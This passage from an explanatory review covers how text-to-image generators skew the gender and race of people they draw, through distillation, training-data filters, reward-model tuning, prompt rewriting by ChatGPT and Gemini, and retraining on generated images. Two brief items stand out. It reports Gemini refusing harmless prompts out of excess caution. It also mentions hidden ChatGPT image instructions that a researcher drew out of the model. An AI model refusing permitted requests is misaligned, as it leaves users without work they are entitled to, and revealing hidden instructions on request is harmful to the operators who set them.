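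The pictures a generator produces at its usual settings matter more to its users than the exact solution. Researchers who compare a model with a corrected version of it need to keep the sampler the same, because a change in the number of steps could otherwise look like a successful correction. Based on the lawyer result, Roos and colleagues suggest that stopping at the number of steps where quality levels off would avoid some of the later rise in bias. Even at the most balanced setting, though, about 95% of the lawyers were men.

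### Models built to draw in a few steps

Many newer generators need only one to eight steps because their developers retrained a slower model to work faster, a process called distillation. This changes the network as well as the sampler, so tests that vary the number of steps in an ordinary model don't show what distillation does.

Distilled models are known to produce less varied pictures than the models they are distilled from. Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, compared SDXL with several distilled versions and found that these fixed most of a picture's structure in the first step, while SDXL took about 30% of its steps. Using SDXL for the first step and a distilled model for the rest restored the variety with almost no loss of speed. They measured how much the pictures differed from one another, which doesn't show what share of the pictures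 depicted any particular group.

Two studies from 2026 did measure bias in generated people. *DefaultShift* found more gender bias in Turbo, a fast model, than in SDXL, and also tested perceived skin tone. In *BiasIG*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored how closely the sex, race and age of generated people matched population figures. Higher scores mean closer matches, and SDXL scored 89.3.

| Fast version of SDXL | Change in gender bias, *DefaultShift* | Shift in skin tone, *DefaultShift* | Population match, Luo and colleagues |
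|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | +0.070 | 0.111 | 87.8 |
| LCM | +0.001 | 0.038 | 86.9 |
| Lightning | +0.001 | 0.016 | 85.8 |

A skin-tone shift of 0.111 means about 11% of the pictures would have to change category to match SDXL's mix, after a correction for chance. It doesn't indicate whether skin became lighter or darker. Lightning's shift was too small to distinguish from zero.

Luo and colleagues call this result bias amplification through distillation, because all three fast models scored below SDXL. The drops are modest. For a job in which half the workers are women, a model that drew 80% men would score 92.9 under their formula, and one that drew 90% men would score 89.0. That difference is slightly larger than the gap between SDXL and Lightning.

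The two studies rank the models in opposite orders. Turbo changed most in *DefaultShift* but had the best population match of the three in the other study, while Lightning changed least and had the worst match. *DefaultShift* compares each fast model directly with SDXL, whereas the other study combines three characteristics and compares them with the population. Even so, the disagreement makes it hard to say which distillation method is safest. Distillation doesn't always add bias. In *DefaultShift*, an LCM version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had slightly less gender bias than the original, a difference of 0.026.

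Guidance complicates these comparisons because, in *DefaultShift*, SDXL used 30 steps and a guidance scale of 5, while Turbo used four steps with guidance switched off. Distillation can build the effect of guidance into the new network, so switching it off may not make Turbo less skewed. In another fast model, DMD2, the colours of everyday objects shifted much as they did when SDXL's guidance scale was raised to about 15. Turbo's colour shift did not follow that pattern, so its extra gender bias may have another cause.

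Results for other fast models are similarly mixed. In the workforce comparison by Girrbach and colleagues, Flux and its distilled version, Flux-Schnell, amplified male majorities about equally often. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compares three fast models with US census figures for race. Flux-Schnell came closest, with an average distance of 0.310, followed by Imagen-4 Fast at 0.312, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was furthest away. Measuring how much of the skew distillation added would require comparing each fast model with the slower model behind it.

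## DALL-E 2's training filter and later tuning on human preferences

Developers usually remove some of the collected images before training a generator, and many later tune the model on people's judgements of its pictures. Both steps can change how often a group appears, even if the model fits its data perfectly.

### How a filter for sexual images removed women

OpenAI's June 2022 post *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned images it had collected from the internet. The company preferred losing harmless images to missing harmful ones, because it is easier to teach a model something new later than to make it forget what it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images broke none of the company's rules.

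To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more images of men than women, while the filtered model generated almost only men.

OpenAI suggested two reasons for the filter's bias. Women and men might be about equally common in the data, but more of the pictures of women might be sexualised. The classifiers might also have mistaken harmless pictures of women for sexual ones. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* gives the same two reasons.

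The filters used only the images, so OpenAI could measure the shift independently by counting selected words in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent.

Those drops would be too small to explain the result for "a ceo" if they applied evenly to all pictures. If women were 25% of the CEOs in the unfiltered data, keeping 86% of the women and 94% of the men would lower women's share only to 23.4%. Guidance wouldn't magnify this shift either. The filter would raise the odds of men by the same factor with and without the prompt, and under the simple formula for guidance, the guided odds would rise by only that factor. The filters may have removed an especially large share of the women in pictures of business people. OpenAI gave no counts for the prompt, so chance may also have contributed.

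### Restoring the balance with weights

OpenAI kept the filters and changed how much each remaining image counted in training. In its example, a filter removes 50% of the cat images and 75% of the dog images from an evenly split dataset, so two-thirds of the remaining images show cats. Doubling the training loss for each dog image has the same effect as including it twice, which restores the even split.

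To find weights without deciding in advance which groups to protect, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. It saw equal numbers from each. The weight of an image is then:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered set, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

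Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of people in some job, 250 of them women, and a filter removes 40% of the women and 20% of the men. The share of women falls from 25% to 20%. If the classifier can recognise only gender, each remaining picture of a woman gets a weight of 25/20 = 1.25, and each picture of a man gets 75/80, or about 0.94.

| | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 250 | 750 | 25% |
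| After the filter | 150 | 600 | 20% |
| After weighting | 187.5 | 562.5 | 25% |

The method works only if the classifier is fairly crude. A perfect classifier would learn the filter's exact rule and give the same weight, 0.75 in this example, to every picture that passes the filter, because filtering raises each one's share of the dataset by the same factor. Women would then stay at 20%. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier built on a small CLIP model, which could recognise broad kinds of image but not predict the filter's decision on each one.

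With the weights, the drop in the frequency of "woman" shrank from 14% to 1%, and "man" became 1% more frequent than in the unfiltered data. (The post lists the two words in the opposite order here, which must be a slip given its earlier figures.) After OpenAI trained the filtered GLIDE model further with these weights, its pictures were much closer to the unfiltered model's on the prompts where the company had noticed bias.

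Weights can restore a group's share but not the content of the deleted pictures. In the example, 150 pictures of women have to represent 250, so the model trains on less varied pictures of women. If a filter removes every picture of some group, weights cannot restore that group's share.

### Two meanings of "training data"

In the example, a model that perfectly copies the filtered pictures, without reweighting them, draws women 20% of the time. It amplifies the imbalance by 5 percentage points compared with the original data, which had 25% women, and doesn't amplify it compared with the filtered data. Both measurements are correct, but only the comparison with the original data includes the effect of the developer's decision about what to remove.

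OpenAI used the unfiltered data as its baseline. It tried only to stop the filters from adding bias and left the bias already in the data alone. Even if the weights worked as intended, DALL-E 2 could therefore still draw far too few women, as Luccioni and colleagues later found.

The "original" data may also have been filtered. LAION's developers, for example, had already filtered theirs with CLIP. A study that uses LAION as its baseline cannot detect any imbalance this filtering introduced.

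### Filters for attractive pictures

Some filters select images for their visual appeal. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which helped select the training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion, gives each image a score. Of the LAION-5B images with English captions, about 1.2 billion scored at least 4.5, but only about 625,000 scored at least 6.5.

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, examined whom the predictor favours. They compared how often captions contained certain words in the 6.5+ subset and in the 1.2 billion images as a whole, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

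PMI = log(frequency of the word in the 6.5+ subset / frequency in the whole collection)

A positive pointwise mutual information (PMI) value means that the filter is more likely to keep images with that word in the caption. Among the tested words for social groups, "woman" and "women" had the highest PMI and appeared in 15,706 captions in the subset. The filter tended to exclude images whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. Only 102 captions in the subset contained "gay" or "gays", 20 contained "lesbian" or "lesbians", and none contained "non-binary".

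This filter favours women, whereas OpenAI's filters removed them. A model could match the 6.5+ subset exactly and still draw a higher proportion of women than the larger collection contains. But the additional women may appear mostly in portraits and fashion photographs, in which case the pictures of engineers could be as male as before. Taylor and colleagues didn't count women by occupation. They also counted words in captions rather than people, which makes the results for race especially hard to interpret, since "white" may describe a dress or a wall.

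The predictor favours captions that mention women, so it is unlikely to have caused the general shift toward men that Girrbach and colleagues found in early versions of Stable Diffusion.

For skin tone, the result depends on whether the test uses real or generated faces. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) lightened and darkened the skin in 54 generated pictures of people and 210 real photographs, leaving the rest of each picture unchanged. On the generated pictures, choosing the one that the LAION-Aesthetics predictor scored highest out of four shifted the selection toward darker skin by about one step on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. The shift disappeared on the real photographs, where the predictor mainly gave lower scores to altered pictures, whether the skin was lightened or darkened.

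### Why a small difference in reward matters

In preference tuning, people first compare generated pictures and choose the ones they prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the generator to produce pictures that score higher with this model. Most of the open-weight generators on LMArena, a popular public ranking, have been through some form of this tuning, according to *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026).

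Without a restraint, the best strategy would be to draw only the highest-scoring picture for each prompt. Many methods therefore penalise the generator for moving away from its original distribution, p₀. The new distribution p should make this as large as possible:

average reward − β·KL(p‖p₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log(p/p₀) over the new model's pictures, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best p, moving a little probability from one picture to another can't bring any gain, so r(x) − β·log(p(x)/p₀(x)) must be the same for every picture x, where r(x) is its reward. Rearranging gives:

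p(x) ∝ p₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this derivation in full, and *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) applies the same weighting to image generators.

Now suppose that the rewards for men and women have the same spread, but the average for men is higher by Δ. Adding up p(x) over each group gives:

new odds of men = old odds × exp(Δ/β)

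The effect depends on Δ relative to β, so a difference too small to notice in a single pair of pictures can change the shares a lot. The table starts from a generator that draws 75% men.

| β | Share of men if men score 0.1 higher | Share of men if women score 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 52% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 29% |

Tuning can therefore amplify a majority, shrink it or reverse it, depending on which group the reward model scores higher. The shares can change even if both groups have the same average score, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same average, but with standard deviations of 0.15 for men and 0.10 for women, the odds that an image shows a man nearly double at β = 0.1.

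GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this objective reduces diversity by design, whichever algorithm developers use. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from the pairs of pictures without a separate reward model, aims for the same distribution under its assumptions. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that the rewards and the original model also affect how concentrated the result is. In practice, tuning also tends to stop before it reaches the optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

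### Whom reward models favour

One source of bias is people's preference for attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues had 47 participants rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Even between two real photographs, participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, including when the instructions asked them to judge image quality. They rated attractiveness only after ranking the faces, so the ranking may have influenced the ratings.

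The researchers then edited single features of celebrity photographs and scored the results with several reward models. Of the 40 features, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores from four of the five models trained on human preferences, including PickScore (0.64) and HPSv2.1 (0.68), a version of the Human Preference Score. The exception was ImageReward, whose developers asked people to judge fidelity, harmlessness and how well the image matched the text. But the edits to attractiveness may have changed other features too. PickScore's scores also rose with youth and lipstick, so a preference for attractive faces may be hard to separate from a preference for young women.

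In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) examined the human choices behind two reward models, HPSv2.0 and PickScore. They grouped pairs of pictures, one showing a man and the other a woman, by activity. In the HPSv2.0 data, people more often preferred the picture of the man for 18 of 26 activities. In the PickScore data, they more often preferred the picture of the woman for 11 of 18, which is not far from an even split.

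The reward models were biased in the same direction as their training data. Cai and colleagues generated pictures of men and women doing 42 activities and scored them against captions that used the word "person" for either gender. HPSv2.0 scored the pictures of men 0.60 standard deviations higher on average, while PickScore scored the pictures of women 0.12 higher. HPSv2.1, the successor to HPSv2.0, also slightly favoured women.

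*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models' scores for matched pictures that differed mainly in race or gender. The models tended to score men higher for jobs that mostly men hold in the United States, and women higher for jobs that mostly women hold. They also scored men higher for many female-majority jobs, but didn't similarly favor women for male-majority jobs. Tuning with such scores would therefore amplify male majorities more reliably than female ones. Girrbach and colleagues found the same asymmetry in newer generators.

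### Measuring people before and after tuning

The clearest figures for a model before and after tuning come from a video generator that Cai and colleagues tuned separately with several image reward models. Their prompts named an ethnicity and an activity but no gender. They also built two reward models from 2.94 million pairs of pictures, labelling the man as the better choice in every pair for one model and the woman for the other. The table converts their gender scores into percentages.

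| Reward model used for tuning | Men's lead in its scores (standard deviations) | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Built to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Built to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

In every case, the share moved toward the gender that the reward model favoured. The two purpose-built models are the best evidence that the reward caused the change, because they differed mainly in which gender the labels favoured.

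The strength of a reward model's gender preference poorly predicted how much it shifted the videos. HPSv2.1 favoured women only slightly, yet it changed the videos more than the model built to prefer women. One possible reason is that the researchers measured preferences on still pictures from another generator, and the reward models may score frames from the video model differently. The mix of rewards may matter too. T2V-Turbo, a published video generator that its developers tuned with HPSv2.1 and two other models, produced 92% men, compared with 88% for the generator it was based on.

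Two other studies used reward models to adjust the starting noise of each picture without changing the generator. This method, ReNO, shows the direction in which a reward changes a picture, but not the share of each group that a tuned generator would produce. Mannering and colleagues applied it with HPSv2.1 to 300 generated faces. Sixty-one changed from male to female and three from female to male, which raised the share of women by about 19 percentage points. Most faces that changed age group became younger. The researchers also tuned the weights of a small face generator with PickScore. Its faces became younger and more feminine, and many non-white faces became white.

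Abdel Magid and colleagues found that optimising pictures for a higher score often turned non-white people white. They searched for starting noise that produced people of a chosen race and gender, then raised each picture's score using a prompt that mentioned neither. Of the pictures that first showed non-white people, 89.2% showed white people after optimisation with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Nearly all the white people stayed white. At the HPS rate, a set of pictures with 60% white people would end up with about 96%. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men, the opposite of the shift HPSv2.1 produced.

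Part of this may be a return to the generator's defaults. The researchers had to search for noise that produced non-white people, and almost any change to that noise might bring back the people the generator usually draws. But when they lowered the reward instead of raising it, non-white people mostly stayed non-white, so the direction of the reward mattered. The results also don't show that HPS simply scores lighter skin higher. When Xu changed only skin lightness, HPSv2 gave higher scores to darker skin on generated faces and to slightly lighter skin on real ones.

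Optimising for PickScore also made pictures more sexual, especially those of women. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that the share of pictures a classifier flagged as unsafe rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. If a company filters its model's output for nudity, it will discard more pictures of women, much as OpenAI's filters did with the training data.

Tuning can also make faces more alike without changing the share of any group. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar FLUX's faces were across prompts for different people. The similarity score rose from 0.280 to 0.348 with one tuning method and 0.391 with another, both using HPSv2.1 as the reward. Adding CLIP as a second reward lowered the scores to 0.252 and 0.276, so tuning doesn't always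 reduce variety.

### Correcting the reward

Developers can correct a reward model's scores before using them to tune a generator. Mannering and colleagues adjusted each score for the face's predicted attractiveness. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut the correlation between attractiveness and the HPSv3 score from 0.33 to 0.09. A similar correction could remove a reward model's preference for one gender.

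Cai and colleagues argue that a neutral reward would reinforce the imbalance in a generator that already draws mostly men, and they recommend a reward that favours women. By the formula above, a neutral reward would leave the share of men at 90%. Reducing it to 50% would require dividing the odds of men by nine, which means rewarding images of women about 2.2β more on average than images of men. But the same difference would reduce the share of men from 50% to 10% for prompts that were already balanced, so the correction would have to differ from prompt to prompt.

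## Commercial image services that rewrite prompts

Many people make pictures through a service such as ChatGPT or Gemini, which may edit their prompt before it reaches the image model. A language model or a fixed rule can make the edit, for example by changing "a firefighter" to "a Black female firefighter". Who appears in the pictures then depends on the edit as well as the image model.

Suppose a service adds a gender to a fraction e of its prompts and picks "female" for a share q of those, and the image model always draws the gender in the prompt. If the model would draw a share m of women for the unedited prompt, the result is:

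share of women = (1 − e)·m + e·q

An outsider who finds that 30% of the engineers in a service's images are women can't tell how much the image model and the prompt edits each contribute to that figure. The model might draw 10% women on its own, with edits that add women and men equally often to half of the prompts. It might draw 30% with no edits. Or it might draw 45%, with edits to 60% of the prompts that choose women only 20% of the time, in which case the editing causes most of the skew.

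Outsiders can't measure amplification over the training data, because companies keep that data secret. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists only broad sources: the public internet, partner companies, and material from users, trainers and researchers. Even someone with the training images would need to see the rewritten prompts, because the images that match "a Black female firefighter" give a very different baseline from those that match "a firefighter".

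### OpenAI's edits for DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3

In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a change meant to make images "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population" when a prompt describes a person without specifying race or gender. The company didn't explain the method, but a spokesperson told New Scientist that it involved modifying prompts.

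In OpenAI's internal test, users were 12 times more likely to say that DALL-E 2's pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. That could mean a rise from 1% to 12% of users, or from 8% to 96%. Luccioni and colleagues later found that DALL-E 2 was the most skewed of three generators, so the change either left much of the gender skew in place or didn't apply to the interface they used.

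Prompt rewriting became a normal part of the service with DALL-E 3, released in October 2023. ChatGPT expanded vague requests into detailed descriptions, partly to make the pictures more interesting. When OpenAI tested an early version, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female. The company then changed ChatGPT's instructions so that its rewritten prompts would describe a wider range of people.

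OpenAI scored several versions of this system on how closely their edits followed its guidelines. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the revised ones 64.0. Adding another language model to rewrite the prompt a second time raised the score to as much as 77.1. OpenAI released the 64.0 version because of trade-offs between performance, speed and user experience.

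Rewriting also had side effects. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. Specifying one person's ethnicity could also affect how another person looked. OpenAI tried a prompt about a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist. When the prompt called the guitarist Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too, but calling him African had no such effect.

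*ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) relays Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben's account of hidden instructions that Leben obtained from ChatGPT in December 2023. The instructions required image descriptions to specify gender and ancestry, and to give different ancestries "EQUAL probability", which differs from their shares of the world's population. The rule was gone a month later, so an audit of such a service can go out of date even if the image model stays the same.

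### Gemini's historical pictures

Google launched image generation of people in its Gemini app in early February 2024 and paused it about three weeks later. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes pictures that caused outrage, including Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Gemini also appeared to refuse to show white people. Google published its explanation the day after the pause, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

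In that explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan wrote that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, but had failed to account for prompts that "should clearly not show a range". He said Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan didn't say whether the tuning changed the prompts, the image model or both, so the episode may not be a case of prompt rewriting.

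But a simple rule that adds an ethnicity whenever the prompt lacks one would produce the same fault. It would treat "someone walking a dog," which leaves the person's race open, the same way as "a German soldier in 1943," where the history largely settles it.

The training photographs of such soldiers presumably show almost only white men. If so, Gemini's pictures were wrong because they were less skewed than its data. Reducing skew is an improvement only when a more varied group of people would still fit the prompt.

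Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff seen by NPR (2024). He promised structural changes, new product guidelines and more testing before launches.

### OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o

In March 2025, OpenAI moved image generation from DALL-E 3 into GPT-4o, a model that handles text and images in one network. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives unusually detailed figures on the people GPT-4o depicts. OpenAI used prompts such as "a doctor" for individuals and "three construction workers" for groups, and repeated each 20 times. The table shows the results for individuals, followed by those from a separate test of historical accuracy.

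| | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian people | 7% | 2% |
| Prompts that produced both genders | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Historical accuracy score | 92% | 97% |

GPT-4o's pictures were more varied by race but only slightly more so by gender. For 54% of the prompts, all 20 pictures showed the same gender. This would be rare if the prompts produced even a modest mix of genders. For example, a prompt that produced women 10% of the time would produce only men in just 12% of sets of 20 pictures.

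OpenAI's other measure confirms how skewed single prompts were. Shannon entropy for two genders, with a share p of women, is

H = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 0 when every picture shows the same gender and 1 when the split is even. If every prompt had produced 79% men, the entropy would be 0.74. GPT-4o scored 0.27, the value for a split of about 95 to 5. Since women made up 21% of the people overall, some prompts must have produced mostly women while many more produced almost only men.

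The historical test used prompts such as "the founding fathers", for which OpenAI expected no variation, and measured the share of pictures that matched the expected race or gender. The Gemini episode had shown the need for this kind of test. The score rose from 92% to 97%, which suggests that a service can show a wider range of people for open prompts without making more historical errors.

OpenAI didn't publish the full set of prompts or any workforce figures for them, so readers can't tell whether 79% men is too high or too low for the jobs in the test. The company said it would use more diverse examples in later training, which would change the model itself. It has also continued to rewrite prompts. According to Popular AI, one of OpenAI's interfaces for programmers automatically revises image prompts and shows the new text in a field called "revised_prompt".

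### Less disclosure for newer models

OpenAI's system cards for its next generations of image models contain no comparable figures. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, focuses on how often the service blocks forbidden pictures and on biological risks. It also describes a "thinking mode" in which the system researches and develops a basic prompt before producing the picture. This gives a language model more influence over who appears, but the card doesn't measure the effect. The September card for Images 2.5 divides its tests into categories such as sexual content, hate and violence, but has no category for representation.

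Google's model cards are similar. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) compare the models with competitors on picture quality, editing and diagrams, and recommend them for "historically accurate scenes". For the later model, Google also tested the variety of styles in non-realistic images. Neither card reports the gender or race of the people in the pictures, but the company's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) mentions that specialist teams evaluated representation.

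Both companies have newer models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists Nano Banana 2.1, with a card updated in October 2026. OpenAI announced Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026, in *Introducing Images 2.6*, and reported that people make 4 billion pictures a week with its products. According to OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, the Images 2.6 card covers capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and ways to trace where a picture came from.

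### What happens when the prompt asks for diversity

Independent audits have to fill this gap, and most are small. Raza, Powers and colleagues tested whether an instruction in the prompt can correct a generator's skew in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (September 2025). They used five occupations (CEO, nurse, software engineer, teacher and athlete) and five generators, including the closed services DALL-E 3 and Google's Imagen 4. For each occupation they made ten pictures with a plain prompt, such as "A CEO in an office", and ten with an added request for diversity. At least two people labelled each picture.

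The table averages their results over the five occupations. The distance is the average gap between each occupation's gender split and an even split, in percentage points. With only ten pictures per occupation, a generator that assigned gender at random with equal odds would average about 12 points.

| Generator | Women, plain prompt | Women, diversity request | Distance, plain prompt | Distance, diversity request |
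|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 64% | 72% | 22 | 30 |
| Imagen 4 | 58% | 84% | 32 | 38 |
| Grok-2 Image | 40% | 82% | 50 | 48 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57% | 60% | 31 | 30 |
| SDXL Turbo | 40% | 78% | 50 | 36 |

The request raised the share of women in every generator, but only SDXL Turbo moved much closer to an even split. In the other generators, it often replaced one extreme with another. Imagen 4's software engineers went from 0% to 90% women, and its CEOs from all white to none white. Grok-2's CEOs and software engineers went from all men to all women.

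One likely reason is that the generator makes each picture separately. A single portrait can't be diverse, so a request for diversity may make the generator draw the kind of person described as diverse in captions. To get a mixture over many pictures, a service can pick a gender at random for each one and write it into the prompt. The company can then choose the share of each gender, as long as the image model follows the edited text.

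Prompt edits that don't mention gender can also change the gender of the people depicted. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues generated 15,000 portraits of people in five hospital professions, using six models that anyone can download and run. They avoided closed services because those hide their prompt edits. Each prompt described the portrait as "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral", or used no adjective, and the researchers generated 100 pictures for each combination of model, profession and wording. They labelled gender by eye.

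FLUX.1-dev drew men in 5% of "beautiful" portraits of surgeons and 67% of "corporate" ones. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's portraits of paramedics, the share of men ranged from 21% to 94% depending on the adjective. A language model that adds such words to a prompt only to make the picture more attractive could therefore change who appears in it. But the effect varies by model and job. Qwen-Image drew only male surgeons and hospital directors whatever the adjective, and all six models tested drew only women as nurses.

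### Falling short of the workforce and overshooting it

Commercial services deviate from workforce gender shares in different directions. In Contreras's 2025 test of 13 commercial systems, men were overrepresented on average in all three groups of professions. In the study by Raza and colleagues, women made up 70% of the CEOs and 60% of the software engineers that DALL-E 3 generated from plain prompts, though they are a minority in both jobs in the United States. Only 30% of its nurses were women, compared with 87% of US registered nurses. The sample was small, at ten pictures per job, but a service that matched the workforce would almost never show seven men among ten nurses.

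Imagen 4 followed the stereotypes for these jobs more closely. All ten of its nurses were women, and none of its ten software engineers were. A service that exactly matched the workforce would draw ten women as nurses about a quarter of the time. If the true share of women among software engineers is 20%, it would draw no women in ten images about 11% of the time. Neither result alone proves that Imagen 4 misses the workforce share.

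Raza and colleagues' results for DALL-E 3 differ from OpenAI's own by more than chance can explain. OpenAI counted 86% men and 90% white people, while Raza and colleagues found 64% women and, among people labelled Asian, Black or white, 84% Asian people. The two tests used different prompts. OpenAI also ran its test through ChatGPT, while the researchers used the programming interface, so the tests may have measured different prompt edits applied to the same image model.

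Evidence on Gemini itself is thinner. T2I-BiasBench's *Beauty Standards* page reports that the people in Gemini's images for prompts about beauty were 33.3% white, 33.3% Black, 20% Latine and 13.3% Asian, percentages that fit a sample of just 15 people. The page also gives Gemini a "bias amplification score" of 0.33, which is the same as the page's figure for the gap between white and non-white people in the output. It concludes that Gemini corrects the bias in its training data, but that conclusion has no basis because Google hasn't published those data.

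### Balanced on average, skewed for each prompt

With plain prompts, Imagen 4 drew only men as software engineers and only women as nurses and teachers. Women made up 40% and 50% of the people it drew in the other two occupations. The average across all five was 58% women, which looks close to balanced because the all-male and all-female occupations largely cancel out.

This cancelling can only make a service look better. If P is the share of women for a prompt, then

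|average of P − 50| ≤ average of |P − 50|

For Imagen 4, the overall average is 8 points from 50%, while the individual prompts are an average of 32 points from 50%. These two figures are equal only when no two prompts lean in opposite directions. A company could bring its overall average to 50% by adding more prompts about nurses to its test, without changing its pictures of engineers. A person who asks for a software engineer sees only the results for that prompt, so an audit needs to report each prompt separately or average the distances from 50%.

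### What a service should aim for

An even split is easy to test, and it suits people who don't want pictures to repeat the inequalities of the present workforce. For race, however, the result depends on how the company divides people up. OpenAI's 2025 test used seven categories, including East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian. Equal shares for all seven would make 43% of the people pictured Asian. Merging those three into one category would cut that to 20%.

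Matching each group's real share of a population avoids this problem because those shares don't depend on how finely the categories are drawn. But a company still has to choose which population to match. Well over half of the world's people live in Asia, so pictures that matched the world's population would look wrong to many users in Brazil or Nigeria. National workforce figures would fit those users better, but they would also reproduce whatever exclusion shaped each profession.

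OpenAI says its long-term goal is to tailor the images it generates from vague prompts to the user's location, and that no single balance is "correct". Location is a sensible guide when a local clinic wants "a doctor" for its poster, but a poor one when a teacher in Norway is preparing a lesson about Kenya. Using location would also make audits harder, because researchers in different countries would get different pictures from the same prompt.

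Critics of intervention object to edits that users never asked for. Popular AI cites a developer who requested a picture of a child named Kate cooking with friends and got children of five different ethnicities. It also cites an experiment with 1,891 participants, many of whom had to recreate a given picture. Automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 on that task. This shows that rewriting can get in the way when users know exactly what they want, but the experiment tested rewriting in general, so it doesn't show how much harm edits for diversity do.

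That is a good argument for following detailed prompts closely, but it doesn't settle what to draw when the user types only "a doctor". Even if the service leaves that prompt alone, the training data, filters, guidance and tuning shape the mix of people in the pictures. Before OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions, the people DALL-E 3 drew were mostly white, young and female, which users hadn't asked for either. Hidden edits are harder to defend than visible ones, because a developer who sees in the revised prompt that the service added five ethnicities can ask for something else, while DALL-E 2's users in 2022 had to guess why their pictures had changed.

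## Training new models on generated images

People post many generated images online, and developers train new generators on images collected from the web. Many commentators conclude that the bias must grow with each generation of models. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) lists feedback as one of four mechanisms of gender bias in AI, because "biased output becomes part of the data on which the next model trains". Creative Bloq's *AI's gender bias is even worse than reality* describes a loop that "makes things worse with every iteration".

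Generated images get into training data. LAION-5B already contained some, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Whether they make each model worse than the last depends on how much skew a model adds to its data and how many of the training images are real.

### Three rounds of arithmetic

Suppose 75% of the real pictures for some job show men, which is odds of 3 to 1, and every model doubles the odds in its training data, perhaps because of guidance. The first model, trained only on real pictures, draws men at odds of 6 to 1, or 85.7% of the time. In each later training set, generated pictures make up a share s and real ones the rest:

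men in the next training set = (1 − s)·75% + s·(men in the last model's output)

| Men in the output | s = 10% | s = 50% | s = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 85.7% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| After one round of retraining | 86.4% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
| After two rounds | 86.5% | 90.1% | 96.0% |
| After three rounds | 86.5% | 90.5% | 98.0% |
| After many rounds | 86.5% | 90.6% | nearly 100% |

When generated images make up 10% of the training data (s = 10%), feedback adds less than one percentage point to the 10.7 points that the first model added on its own. At s = 100%, the odds that an image shows a man double every round, and the share of women approaches zero.

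If the share of generated pictures in the training set, s, stays fixed below 100%, the share of women eventually stabilizes, because the real pictures add women to the data every round. At s = 50%, women would make up 12.5% of the next training set even if the model drew only men, because they make up 25% of the real pictures. The share of women keeps falling if developers use only generated pictures or if s keeps rising toward 100%.

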